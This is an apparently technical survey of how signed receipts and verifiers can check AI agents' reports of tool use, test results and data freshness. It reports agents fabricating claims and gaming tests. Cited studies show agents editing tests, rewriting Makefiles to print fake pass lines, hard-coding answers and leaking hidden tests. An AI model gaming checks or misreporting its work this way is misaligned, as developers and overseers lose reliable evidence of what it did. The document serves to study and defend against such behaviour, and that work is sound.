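The program derives five key pairs from one master secret, with a different pair for each domain that can have signed entries. Because the keys differ, a signature made for an inference fails if someone presents the same statement as a verified tool result. The library has no function for signing model narration or untrusted text. The database rejects any entry without a valid signature from one of the five domains. In Maxwell's test, it rejected all 100 bad entries (50 of model narration and 50 signed with forged keys) and accepted all 200 good ones.

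Having no signer for the agent's prose is a stronger protection than a warning label, which can get lost when a program copies the text into a prompt, or be overlooked by a reader. Without a signer, there is no signed prose to mistake for evidence. This protection still depends on the surrounding code choosing the right domain. If a programmer passes the text of a web page to the tool-result signer, it will produce a valid signature. The protection also depends on the agent having no access to the master secret.

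Web claims can be legitimately admitted through the inference domain once the program counts enough independent sources. Many websites reprint the same agency story, so the program first groups near-identical pages and counts each group as one source. Maxwell tested how much rewriting defeats this grouping. The program grouped every set of copies when about 15% of the wording differed, 40% of the sets when about 30% differed, and none when about 45% differed. Three sites that have each rewritten the same rumour can therefore count as three independent sources.

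### From a sentence to a receipt

Labels of either kind help the reader of a report only if something connects the agent's sentences to the records. In NABAOS, the model makes this connection. The runtime instructs it to end each reply with a structured list of every factual claim, its category and the receipt that supports it. The verification engine applies the check for each claim's category. The user sees the reply with a trust level for each claim or paragraph, from "Fully Verified" down to "Unreliable", with "Ungrounded" for claims that have no evidence. If a reply contradicts its receipts, an operator can choose to block it, for example for a trading bot, or only to show a warning.

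Models do not always supply the list. Basu reports compliance rates of about 92% for Claude, 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models, and the engine treats a reply without the list as entirely ungrounded. This default is safe, but about 8% to 15% of replies lose their labels for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Basu writes that the engine can still catch invented calls, wrong counts and false absences without the list. How it would do so is unclear, because without a cited identifier the engine has nothing to look up and would have to work out from the prose which call a sentence refers to.

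Epistemic-guard works from the prose by design, in two stages, and needs no list from the model.

1. **Finding the claims.** The program masks negations, conditionals, quotations and code. A small neural network, which runs on an ordinary processor, then scores each remaining clause on whether it claims a completed action with an outside effect, such as deleting a file or sending a message. If no clause does, the reply passes without any receipt.
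2. **Finding the receipts.** For each claim, the program collects the receipts of that turn, verifies their signatures, and discards every call that was rejected or failed. It then looks for a call of the right kind with the right target among its arguments. If the agent writes "I deleted report.txt", a receipt for deleting `old-report.txt` does not count, and neither does a delete call with no arguments.

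When nothing matches, the program marks the unsupported words and returns a prompt asking the agent to correct itself.

As Maxwell describes it, the second stage compares the agent's prose with what the agent asked for. The receipt holds only a hash of the output, so the program can confirm that the agent ran the tests but cannot detect a mismatch between a count of 412 in the agent's prose and a count of 397 in the log. NABAOS can detect the mismatch because its runtime extracts the counts and facts into the receipt.

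### NyayaVerifyBench

Basu tested NABAOS on NyayaVerifyBench, a set of 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Each scenario contains a user's request, simulated tool output and an agent's reply. The reply is correct in 600 scenarios. In the other 1,200, Basu added an error to a correct reply, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". There are six types of error, with 200 cases of each.

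| Error in the reply | Detected |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claims nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Gets a fact wrong | 89.1% |
| Gets a count wrong | 87.6% |
| States an inference as a fact | 82.3% |
| Cites a page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Overall, Basu reports that NABAOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct replies, and added about 12 milliseconds. The best of the other methods, a small classifier trained on features of the text, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences detected 45%.

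The overall figure does not match the table. The six types are equally large, so the total should be the plain average of their rates, which is 87.2%. Basu also breaks the results down by language, again into equal groups, and those rates average 90.8%. Both breakdowns cover the same 1,200 cases, so the averages should agree, but they differ by about 43 cases. Also, none of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200 (94.2% would be 188.4). Basu may have averaged over several models or runs, but does not say so. The result is probably best read as roughly 87% to 91%.

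The 94.2% detection rate for invented calls is more informative than the total. Basu calls this check deterministic, and it only involves looking up an identifier in a list of receipts. Yet the system missed almost 6% of the cases. The lookup can hardly have failed, so the engine must have lost them earlier, perhaps because the reply had no usable list or because the engine did not recognise the reference. The paper does not break down the misses. The results by language suggest a similar problem with numbers. Detection was lowest in Chinese, at 88.7%. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, and Basu attributes the low rate to the engine sometimes misreading these numbers before comparing them with the receipt.

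Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. The benchmark has no close counterpart to the overstatements that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions. The claim "Deployed and healthy" cites a real call and quotes its result correctly, but attributes the result to the wrong commit.

Claims at the "Fully Verified" trust level were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. Claims marked "Ungrounded" were still correct 71.2% of the time, so a missing receipt is weak evidence that a claim is false.

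### Frozen cases and live traces

Maxwell first tested epistemic-guard on 250 cases fixed in advance, 122 with an unsupported claim of action and 128 without. The program classified 93.2% of the cases correctly. It detected 96.7% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the other cases.

These cases are easier than they sound. In 100 of them, a model was chatting without tools, so any claim to have done something was false and there were no receipts to match. The program scored 91.0% on that group with or without its receipt stage. Maxwell wrote and labelled the 50 cases on speech acts himself, and another 100 are paraphrases. After the program's first run on the set, its matching rules changed but its neural network did not, and the changes lowered its score slightly from 94.4%.

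Maxwell then produced 60 live traces, in which two open-weight models called real tool servers that he had set up to succeed, fail, reject calls or crash. The program's accuracy fell to 76.7%. It still caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims (96.2%), but it also flagged 13 of the 34 honest replies (38.2%).

| Method | Accuracy, 250 frozen cases | Accuracy, 60 live traces | False alarms, live traces |
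|---|---|---|---|
| epistemic-guard | 93.2% | 76.7% | 38.2% |
| The same without receipts | 84.8% | 58.3% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B as judge | 86.8% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
| Phi-4-14B as judge | 86.4% | 65.0% | 61.8% |

The most useful comparison for judging the approach removes the receipts, which leaves the program with only its first stage and makes every claim of action look unsupported. On the live traces, adding the receipts corrected 11 verdicts and introduced no errors (p = 0.001). On the frozen cases, it cut false alarms from 27.3% to 10.2%. The receipts hardly affect how many false claims the program catches, because that depends on recognising the claims. When Maxwell kept the receipts but replaced the neural network with fixed text patterns, the program caught only 30.3% of the unsupported claims in the frozen set.

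The language-model judges saw the same requests, replies and lists of executed calls as epistemic-guard. On the frozen cases, epistemic-guard beat Mistral-NeMo by 6.4 points (p = 0.0259) and Phi-4 by 6.8 points (p = 0.0095), and it was more than four times as fast. However, Maxwell ran six such comparisons with the judges, and neither difference would remain significant under the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. On the live traces, epistemic-guard was 11.7 points ahead of Phi-4 (p = 0.17) and 3.3 points behind Mistral-NeMo (p = 0.79), and neither difference was significant even without the correction. Both judges are small models, because Maxwell left out the leading commercial ones to keep the test free and repeatable offline.

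Six of the 13 false alarms arose because the program did not recognise the names of custom tools, such as `execute_sql`. An operator could fix these by registering the names. The other seven are more worrying because an agent that truthfully admits a failure gets a prompt to correct itself. The program split reports of the form "I attempted X, but it failed" at the comma, so the first half looked like a claim of success.

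Maxwell defends the balance by arguing that a false alarm causes one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt stored data. This argument is reasonable when fabrications are common, as in this test, where 26 of 60 replies contained one. If only 50 of 1,000 replies contained one, the same rates would produce about 48 correct alarms and 363 false ones, and people would probably soon stop reading the alarms. The rate of false alarms may be lower in ordinary work, because Maxwell provoked failures on purpose.

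In each evaluation, a single author both built the system and evaluated it. Basu had three annotators label the scenarios, and their labels agreed well, but Basu also designed the errors that the system had to find. Maxwell labelled the frozen cases using his own rules and language-model raters whose work he reviewed. No group of independent human raters checked those labels. For the live traces, he set the labels before the evaluation, based on what the tool servers had returned, which left less room for judgement.

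### Why the match remains a judgement

A verifier that checks a signature or a hash gets the same answer every time, and a wrong answer would require a broken algorithm or a bug. Matching a sentence to a receipt is a classification task, with misses and false alarms. *Actions with Receipts* designs and measures these two kinds of check separately. Its exact checks rejected all 144 tampered receipts, but its simplest test of meaning accepted all 16 claims written to mislead it.

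That test accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source, ignoring single-character words. It would accept "412 passed, 0 failed" when the log reads "397 passed, 15 failed", because two of the three words it counts ("412", "passed" and "failed") are in the log.

Better methods accept fewer unsupported claims but still accept some. On phrasings held out from tuning, word overlap accepted 34.9% of the unsupported claims, a language-model judge accepted 12.5%, and a rule that also looks for conflicting numbers and names accepted 9.4%. That stricter rule also found support for fewer of the claims that needed it, 44.8% compared with 57.8% for word overlap.

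A language model can be very poor at matching an agent's claims to its logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. Simple rules matched the claims that named a file or a command, and a small Claude model judged the rest. The researchers judged 99 of the model's cases by hand and found 63 claims unsupported, 37 of which the model had accepted. Their agreement with the model was so low (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. One unsupported claim was "All tests pass", in a session where the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test.

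Yang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model. They gave it the report, the relevant session records from before the report, and a list of known error patterns. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a one-line request and no list, the same model caught 59.7%. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sampled only claims their rules could not classify, which are probably harder to judge.

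Some disagreements between the annotators and the detector are about what counts as support. In one session the agent reported that a package installer had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent beforehand, the installation had succeeded, and the installer normally creates that file. The detector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterward. Under the signer's rule the claim is an inference, though a very safe one, so a team using such a detector has to decide how strict to be.

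A verifier should therefore report separately whether the receipt is valid and whether the sentence appears to match it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) keeps the claim, the evidence and the result of each check separately identifiable in its records. If a later check contradicts a claim, the system adds the new result without changing the old entries. *LEDGER* (2026) leaves the verdict to human reviewers. It organizes the recorded actions and files around each claim so that a reviewer can trace a reported result to its evidence.

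### Putting the signed value into the reply

The runtime can avoid much of the work of matching reported numbers to receipts by filling in the numbers itself. The agent would write a template such as "`{c-7f3a91.passed}` passed, `{c-7f3a91.failed}` failed", and the runtime would replace each placeholder with the value from that receipt. The agent then cannot change 397 to 412, and the runtime has no numbers to misread in the agent's prose, in any language.

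*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) takes a closely related approach, in which the model still writes the number but attaches the identifier of a structured data entry. Before the user sees the reply, a program compares the number with that entry under a stated rounding rule. The comparison is exact because the identifier specifies which entry to use. If the entry gives the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.7%, the model may write 5.7, or 6 where the rule allows whole numbers. A correct 5.7 without an identifier appears without a verification mark.

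Neither method ensures that the model has declared the right one. An agent could still insert last year's revenue, from a valid receipt, into a sentence about this year. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits financial reports written by agents, records where a number was printed separately from the company, period, unit and scope that the report attaches to it. Errors can also arise before the query runs. *Never the Number* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions such as how many tablets a shop sold three days ago. Before querying the database, the agent must translate the shop's nickname and the relative date. If it picks the wrong shop, the runtime will insert that shop's sales.

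The model can also skip the tool. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a system for electricity networks in which only simulation software computes the technical results. When asked how much capacity one connection point could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. So a runtime that inserts values must also find and mark every number it did not insert. It can find digits reliably but will have more trouble with quantities written in words, such as "all tests", "none" or "about half".

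Inserted values work best for short factual results. For a test run, the runtime can print the command, the commit, the time and the two counts from the receipt above the agent's text, so the developer can read the result without relying on what the agent wrote. Inserted values cannot help with inferences and summaries, because there is no field to copy them from.

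## What if the agent wrote the program whose output was signed?

If an agent writes a program that only prints "412 passed, 0 failed", the runtime can accurately capture that line. The receipt is then valid and its observed fields are true, but most readers will wrongly take it to mean that 412 tests checked the code. In Basu's receipt, for example, no field would show who wrote the program.

The input hash exposes an agent that runs `echo`, but developers usually start their tests with a short command such as `make test`, which runs the steps listed in a project file called the Makefile. A coding agent can normally edit that file, like everything else in the folder.

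Suppose that 15 of the 412 tests fail at first, and the agent then does one of these things and commits the result:

- It fixes the code and leaves the suite untouched.
- It edits the 15 failing tests so that they no longer check anything. (If it deleted them, the count would drop to 397, unless it also added 15 empty tests.)
- It changes the Makefile so that `make test` only prints the line.

| Field | Untouched suite | Weakened suite | Printing script |
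|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and input hash | `make test` | Same | Same |
| Output hash, if the output is only the summary line | "412 passed, 0 failed" | Same | Same |
| Executed, ok, exit status | true, true, 0 | Same | Same |
| Unsaved edits | None | None | None |
| Duration | 106 seconds | About the same | Milliseconds, unless the script waits |
| *Extra:* hash of the test files | Same as before the job | Changed | Same as before the job |
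| *Extra:* hash of the Makefile | Same as before the job | Same as before the job | Changed |
| *Extra:* programs that `make test` started | The test program | The test program | Only a print command |

The commit identifier differs in all three cases, but this isn't a warning sign, because the developer asked for a new commit. A suspicious developer can still use the identifier to compare the new commit with the old one and find the edit, using the extra fields to work out where to look.

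### How often agents game their tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took real bug-fixing tasks and made the tests contradict the written description, either by changing one expected value or by adding a check that conflicted with an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with conflicting checks. On self-contained programming problems with one changed value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

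On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, some of which left the test files untouched. One GPT-5 solution returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so it passed two checks that required different answers.

Later models still cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes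 raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust.

These rates come from impossible tasks set as traps, so they don't carry over to ordinary work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that develops the Qwen models used an automated review to study one model's attempts at bug-fixing tasks during training. The model tampered with the tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the software that runs them in 8.25%. In 30.00%, it fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see. Attempts with tampering passed less often than average, so tampering rarely helped there.

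*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report described. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, though no person checked its verdicts. One of the patches it judged wrong removed a login service's check for an encrypted connection.

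### Recording hashes of the tests

The runtime can hash the test files before the agent starts and again just before the test run, and sign both values:

```
suite_hash = SHA-256( canon( list of (path, SHA-256(contents)), sorted by path ) )
```

This takes very little time and exposes the weakened suite. To expose the printing script, the runtime must also hash the Makefile, the test program and its settings, and the environment, which is often a container image (a packaged set of system files and libraries). It should then run the copy it hashed, because a background process could otherwise swap a file between the hashing and the run.

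A changed hash doesn't show that the change was dishonest. Agents often have good reasons to edit tests, for example when a feature is meant to behave differently, so somebody has to read the edit. Language models are only of limited help. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the larger tasks, the models caught 42% to 65% of it. In one case they missed, the agent had justified its change as "backward compatibility".

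### Tests that the agent cannot change

Just before the run, the runtime can also overwrite the test files with copies stored where the agent has no write access. Zhong and colleagues reverted edited tests this way before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognised particular tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. A person also has to approve every legitimate change to protected tests.

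Hidden tests can leak if the agent is allowed to submit its work repeatedly. METR saw Sol put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

A test suite may check too little even if nobody has changed it. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of 49 tasks, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure was 57.8%. Not every difference is an error. The patches differed on a case stated in the bug report in only 8.2% of tasks with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5.

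*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness on larger programs. Agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although an honest failure to make features work together would produce the same gap. In either case, a receipt for the visible tests would make the program look better than it is.

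### Rerunning the job from a clean checkout

An agent may have altered the machine as well as the project. The runtime can rule this out by repeating the test run elsewhere:

1. It notes the commit that the agent submitted.
2. It starts a separate environment from a stored image that the agent cannot change.
3. It fetches the code at that commit, replaces the tests and the Makefile with protected copies, and installs fixed versions of the libraries.
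4. It switches off network access, runs the tests, and signs a receipt that includes the commit, the hashes of the image and tests, and the result.

This removes the printing script and anything the agent left running on the first machine. It requires a second run, which takes another 106 seconds plus setup in the example but may take hours for large projects. The rerun repeats only the tests; repeating the model's own computation is a harder problem. The rerun can't remove deceptive behaviour from the submitted code. For example, one of Rajan's attack patches skipped the fix only when it detected that either of two particular tests had called it.

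Two runs of the same program can give different results even without cheating, because tests can depend on timing, random numbers or outside services. If each of 412 tests independently fails at random once in 1,000 runs, about a third of runs will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.999^412 ≈ 0.34). A mismatch between two runs is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The runtime should compare the results of each test rather than the output hashes, since timings in the log will change the hash. Rajan ran the reference fix twice on each input and dropped any input whose results differed. This avoids false accusations but leaves the unstable behaviour unchecked.

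Operators can make random tests repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. But an agent that knows the seed can write a program that recognises it and returns answers from a stored table, as one patch in Rajan's sample did. It would be safer for the runtime to choose a new seed for the rerun and record it in the receipt.

Some jobs, such as sending a payment or training a model for several weeks, cannot sensibly be run twice. For these, the reader has only the receipt from the original run.

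### Reading results instead of copying text

The runtime can start the test program itself, collect the result of each test, and calculate the totals. The test-result format in in-toto, a framework for signed records about how software was made, has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the names of the tests that passed, gave warnings, or failed. The runtime can compare these names with the list from before the job to detect a deleted test. A script that prints only a total doesn't provide the names needed for this comparison.

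A more elaborate script could print 412 plausible names, so the runtime must also control the test program. Even then, the agent's code may be able to interfere with the results, because tests often run in the same process as the code they check. Running the code in a separate process prevents this interference, but the tests can then check only the program's external behavior. The operator also has to write and maintain software to read each test program's results.

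### When there is no independent test

When an agent builds something new, it often writes both the code and the tests. A receipt for 412 passing tests then shows only that the code agrees with the agent's understanding of the task. The runtime can still run the new tests on the old code, where they should fail, and on the new code, where they should pass. The Qwen Team requires this of the tests in its training tasks, but *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions. For example, a test that checks only whether a new function exists would fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

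Another model could write the tests, but in Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong patches rejected the correct fix. Rajan could identify those tests because a reference fix existed, but new work has none. Relying on people takes a lot of time. Rajan cites a benchmark whose maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks.

If an agent writes a data analysis script that prints "revenue rose 14%", the signed receipt can show that the script printed this figure when run on a particular data file. An analyst still has to read the script or calculate the figure independently to know whether it is right.

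### Listing who controlled each input

A receipt's meaning depends on who controlled each input to the execution. It is normal for the agent to control the code under test. The result is much weaker evidence if the agent also controls whatever decides whether that code passes. A receipt for the clean rerun could make this visible:

| Input | Recorded value | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `make test` | Runtime |
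| Code under test | Commit 8e21f0 | Agent |
| Test files | Hash e77b... | Operator |
| Makefile | Hash 90aa... | Operator |
| Test program and environment | Image hash 3fd0... | Operator |
| Extra libraries | Hash b218... | Agent |
| Random seed | 7719024 | Runtime |
| Network | Off | Runtime |

The runtime should fill in the last column according to who had write access to the input, not who appears to have edited it last. Git stores an author's name with each commit, but whoever makes the commit can choose that name. If the runtime cannot establish that the agent was unable to change an input, it should list the agent.

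Existing formats already record some of these inputs. Gradle, which makes build software, documents records that include the build tool and its version, the Java tools, the libraries, and the repositories that supplied them. The security company Xygeni lists an in-toto format for system events during a step, which could show that `make test` never started the test program. The runtime would still need to record who could change each input.

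The table lists the extra libraries as controlled by the agent. Some test programs automatically load plug-ins from installed libraries, so the agent might be able to change how the tests run even though the hash of the test files matches. A developer who sees that row should check the libraries before relying on the 412 passes.

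## How can a record show that data was fresh when it was used?

A receipt from last year verifies as easily as one from this morning. To decide whether data was still current when an agent relied on it, a verifier has to compare the times in the record. Suppose an agent trades shares, and its operator allows it to use a price for at most five minutes:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The exchange produces the price | 10:00:00 |
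| The runtime fetches the price from a cache | 10:04:00 |
| The runtime signs the receipt | 10:04:01 |
| The agent relies on the price and places an order | 10:09:00 |

A verifier that counts from the signing time gets an age of 4 minutes 59 seconds and accepts the order, but the price is nine minutes old. The correct test counts from the source:

```
t_use − t_source + e ≤ L
```

Here *L* is the limit and *e* is the largest likely difference between the source's clock and the clock that timed the order. If *L* is five minutes and *e* is two seconds, a price that seems to be 4 minutes 59 seconds old fails because it could be 5 minutes 1 second old.

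Some designs apply the allowance in the other direction. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's general design for attestation between machines, makes the limit large enough to absorb the clock error, which avoids rejecting fresh data but accepts some data that is slightly too old. For a trade, the stricter limit is probably better.

### Fields for the four times

When the runtime runs a test suite, it produces the result itself, so the start and end times are enough to show that the result is fresh. A record of fetched data also needs a source time, and published receipt designs often have no field for it. Basu's receipt has one timestamp and a duration, and Figuera's has only a timestamp, so neither would show that the price was nine minutes old. Basu's benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because its six error types do not include stale values.

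To notice the problem, the runtime has to capture:

- **The source time.** Some replies include it, and web caches often report the age of a stored copy in seconds (240 in this example). The runtime has observed only that the reply gave this figure, so the verifier still has to trust the exchange or the cache. If the reply gives no time, the field should read "unknown". The runtime must not fill it with the fetch time.
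- **The fetch time and the signing time.** These are usually close together, but a runtime that signs receipts in batches could sign long after the fetch.
- **The time of use.** The price receipt can't contain this, because the runtime signs it before the agent does anything with the price. The time belongs in the receipt for the order, along with the call identifier of the price.

The agent chooses which price receipt to cite, and it could cite a new one while using an old price. The runtime should compare the price in the order with the price in the cited output. It can also apply the age test before sending the order, and refuse if the price is too old. If the agent only mentions the price in a reply, the best available estimate of the time of use is when the runtime delivers that reply.

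Models estimate these ages poorly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) warns that models without a sense of elapsed time may rely on outdated context, or may call tools again for data that has not changed. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving the model the elapsed time through a hidden input, but a model with that information can still use data that is past the age limit.

A price can also change one second after the runtime fetches it. Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem when a program checks something and acts on the result after the thing has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 agent tasks to study this problem. They rewrote prompts, monitored the state for changes, and fused tools so that less could happen between check and action. Together these defences cut the share of vulnerable runs only from 12%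 to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

An age limit restricts how long a value has had to change, but does not show that the value stayed the same. Where possible, the party that carries out the action should check the value again. For example, the agent can send an order with a maximum price, and the exchange will refuse to exceed it.

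For the 412 tests, checking hashes is better than checking age. A month-old pass may still hold if the hashes of the code, tests and environment are unchanged and the tests use no outside services, but even a ten-second-old pass can't be relied on if the agent has edited the code since.

### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish when a machine signed a statement, and all three can be used for receipts.

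**Timestamps.** The signer reads its clock and signs the time together with the data. It can give each value its own time, so the record can show 10:00:00 for the price and 10:04:01 for the signature. A timestamp proves only that the signer put that time in the record. The verifier has to trust the signer's clock, and both parties' clocks have to agree closely. The method fails if someone sets the signer's clock back before signing. Trusted execution environments, which are processor-protected areas whose memory the host machine cannot read, do not always prevent this, because many have no internal clock and depend on one the host controls.

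The verifier can send a **nonce**, a fresh, unpredictable number that the signer includes in the signed record. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the signature must be newer than the nonce. This works without synchronised clocks, but it takes an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. The verifier also has to send the nonce before the record is signed, so a customer who first sees a receipt a month later cannot have sent one for it.

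A nonce dates the signature but not the data. If a verifier sends a nonce at 10:04:00, the runtime can sign it a second later together with the price from 10:00:00. To cover this, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the signer also state how old the value was at signing. The verifier can then add two durations. For the share price, this gives:

```
age ≤ (t_use − t_nonce) + (t_sign − t_source)
    =  5 min 0 s        +  4 min 1 s
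    =  9 min 1 s
```

The result is one second too high because the verifier sent the nonce one second before the runtime signed. This error is safe because it makes the data seem older than it is. The verifier measures the first duration on its own clock and takes the second from the signer, so the two clocks need not show the same time, but the verifier must trust the signer's figure.

With **epoch identifiers**, a distributor sends a new identifier to all signers and verifiers at regular intervals, such as once a minute. Each signer puts the latest identifier into its records, and a verifier accepts a record if the identifier is one of the last few it received. If nobody can predict the identifiers, this proves the signature is no older than the identifier. Only the distributor needs a clock. The verifier does not have to store a separate number for every signer, which helps an operator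 with thousands of runtimes.

The verifier has to keep several recent epoch identifiers because delivery times vary. If delivery can take three minutes and each identifier lasts one minute, the verifier must accept about three earlier ones. It then can't distinguish a record signed now from one signed three minutes ago. Like a nonce, an epoch identifier doesn't show how old the data is.

Epoch identifiers are vulnerable during delivery. An attacker who can alter them can keep every participant in the same epoch indefinitely, and one who can block them can keep a single machine in an old epoch. Signing and numbering the identifiers exposes both attacks, but it does not stop an attacker from delaying them, and a verifier that receives them late may accept an old record as fresh.

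### Presenting an old receipt again

The session identifier shows whether an agent has submitted a receipt from an earlier job, provided the agent did not choose the identifier. Ideally, the developer's system picks a random identifier when the job starts and gives it directly to the runtime. The identifier then also works as a nonce, because no receipt that contains it can be older than the job.

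Within a job, the call identifier exposes an agent that cites one payment receipt as proof of two payments.

NABAOS keeps a separate list of receipts for each session, so an identifier from an old session should fail the lookup. But its receipts have no session field, so someone who receives one outside the system cannot tell which job it came from.

Neither identifier helps if the agent runs the tests, gets 412 passes, and then edits the code again, because the receipt still belongs to the right job and nobody has used it before. To catch the later edit, the verifier has to compare the commit in the receipt with the commit the agent submitted.

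A dishonest signer can also sign the same event twice. In Sello, Figuera's protocol in which the outside service signs, encryption would make the two receipts look different. Figuera's remedy counts receipts as one event if they have the same signing key, reference to the agent's authorization, type of action, input and output hashes, and timestamp to the second. This rule also merges two real, identical calls made in the same second. And since the service writes the timestamp, it could avoid the rule by changing the time slightly. If the runtime issued an identifier for each call, the agent's owner could address both problems by comparing the receipts with the runtime's list of calls.

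### Whose clock to trust

A developer can rely on the runtime's clock if they trust the operator and the agent has no permission to change the clock. A customer who doubts the operator needs a timestamp from someone other than the operator.

One source is a timestamping authority, a service that signs the current time together with a hash that someone sends it. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, defined the usual protocol:

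1. The operator sends the authority a hash, usually with a nonce.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It does not see the data behind the hash.
3. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the time, a unique serial number and the nonce. The token may also state the accuracy of the time.
4. The operator checks the token and stores it with the receipt.

The accuracy matters when the order of two events matters. Two tokens normally establish which event came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of the two errors. If each time is accurate to one second, a difference of 1.5 seconds is too small, unless the authority guarantees that its tokens are always in order.

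The operator should send a hash of the receipt's signature. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, recommends this in its post *Trusted Time in Sigstore*, because the token then shows when the signature existed, not only when the data did.

A timestamp token proves that a receipt existed by a certain time, but an operator can get a token today for a receipt signed last year. A nonce from the verifier proves that the receipt was signed after the nonce was sent. If the verifier sends a nonce at 10:04:00 and the authority timestamps the signed receipt that includes it at 10:04:03, the runtime must have signed between those times, give or take clock errors. The price in the receipt could still be from 10:00:00, about four minutes before the runtime signed it.

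A transparency log, an append-only public record whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed, can also provide the time at which it accepted an entry. This time has the same limit as a timestamp token, and it can be less secure than the rest of the log. Sigstore acknowledged that the times in its log, Rekor, came from the log's internal clock and were not part of the append-only structure, which made them "mutable without detection". Sigstore therefore added support for timestamping authorities, and according to its documentation, clients can use either source of time.

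### Receipts signed with a stolen key

If someone steals a signing key, its operator revokes it by telling verifiers to stop accepting it. Receipts signed before the theft should remain valid, so verifiers need to distinguish them from later ones. They can't rely on the time inside a receipt, because the thief can write any date there.

Sello uses the log's time instead. It publishes a list of revoked keys, each with a time called `revoked_at`. A verifier rejects a receipt if the key that signed it is on the list and the log accepted the receipt at or after `revoked_at`. If a thief signs a receipt after the revocation and dates it a month earlier, the verifier still rejects it, because the log assigns it the current time.

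The rule does not cover the time between the theft and the revocation, as Figuera acknowledges. Suppose a thief copies a key at 09:00 on Monday and the service revokes it at 17:00 on Wednesday. Any forged receipt that enters the log during those 56 hours passes, even if the date inside it is a month old. The service could set `revoked_at` back to Monday morning, but verifiers would then reject its genuine receipts from those days too.

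Verifiers may use a stored copy of the key list for up to 24 hours, so some could accept forgeries until Thursday afternoon. Because Figuera recommends that services submit receipts to the log in the background, a genuine receipt signed just before the revocation may reach the log just after it and fail verification. A verifier could catch many backdated forgeries by requiring the signer's time and the log's time to be close, but the limit would have to allow for delays in submission.

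As far as Figuera knows, using log time for revocation is new, but the underlying idea is older. Adams and colleagues had already suggested using timestamps to show that a signature was made before the key's certificate was revoked. Sigstore uses log times for a similar purpose. It issues certificates that last only ten minutes, and verifiers check that the signature's recorded time falls within that period. This greatly limits the use of a stolen key, though not of a stolen account that can request new certificates.

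Sello's use of Rekor as its reference log creates a practical difficulty. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, version 2 no longer returns signed timestamps with its proofs, so clients have to get the time from a separate authority. It also no longer accepts entries in COSE, the signature format that Sello uses. Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, so Sello's rule can still work there, but the owner then has to trust the log operator's clock.

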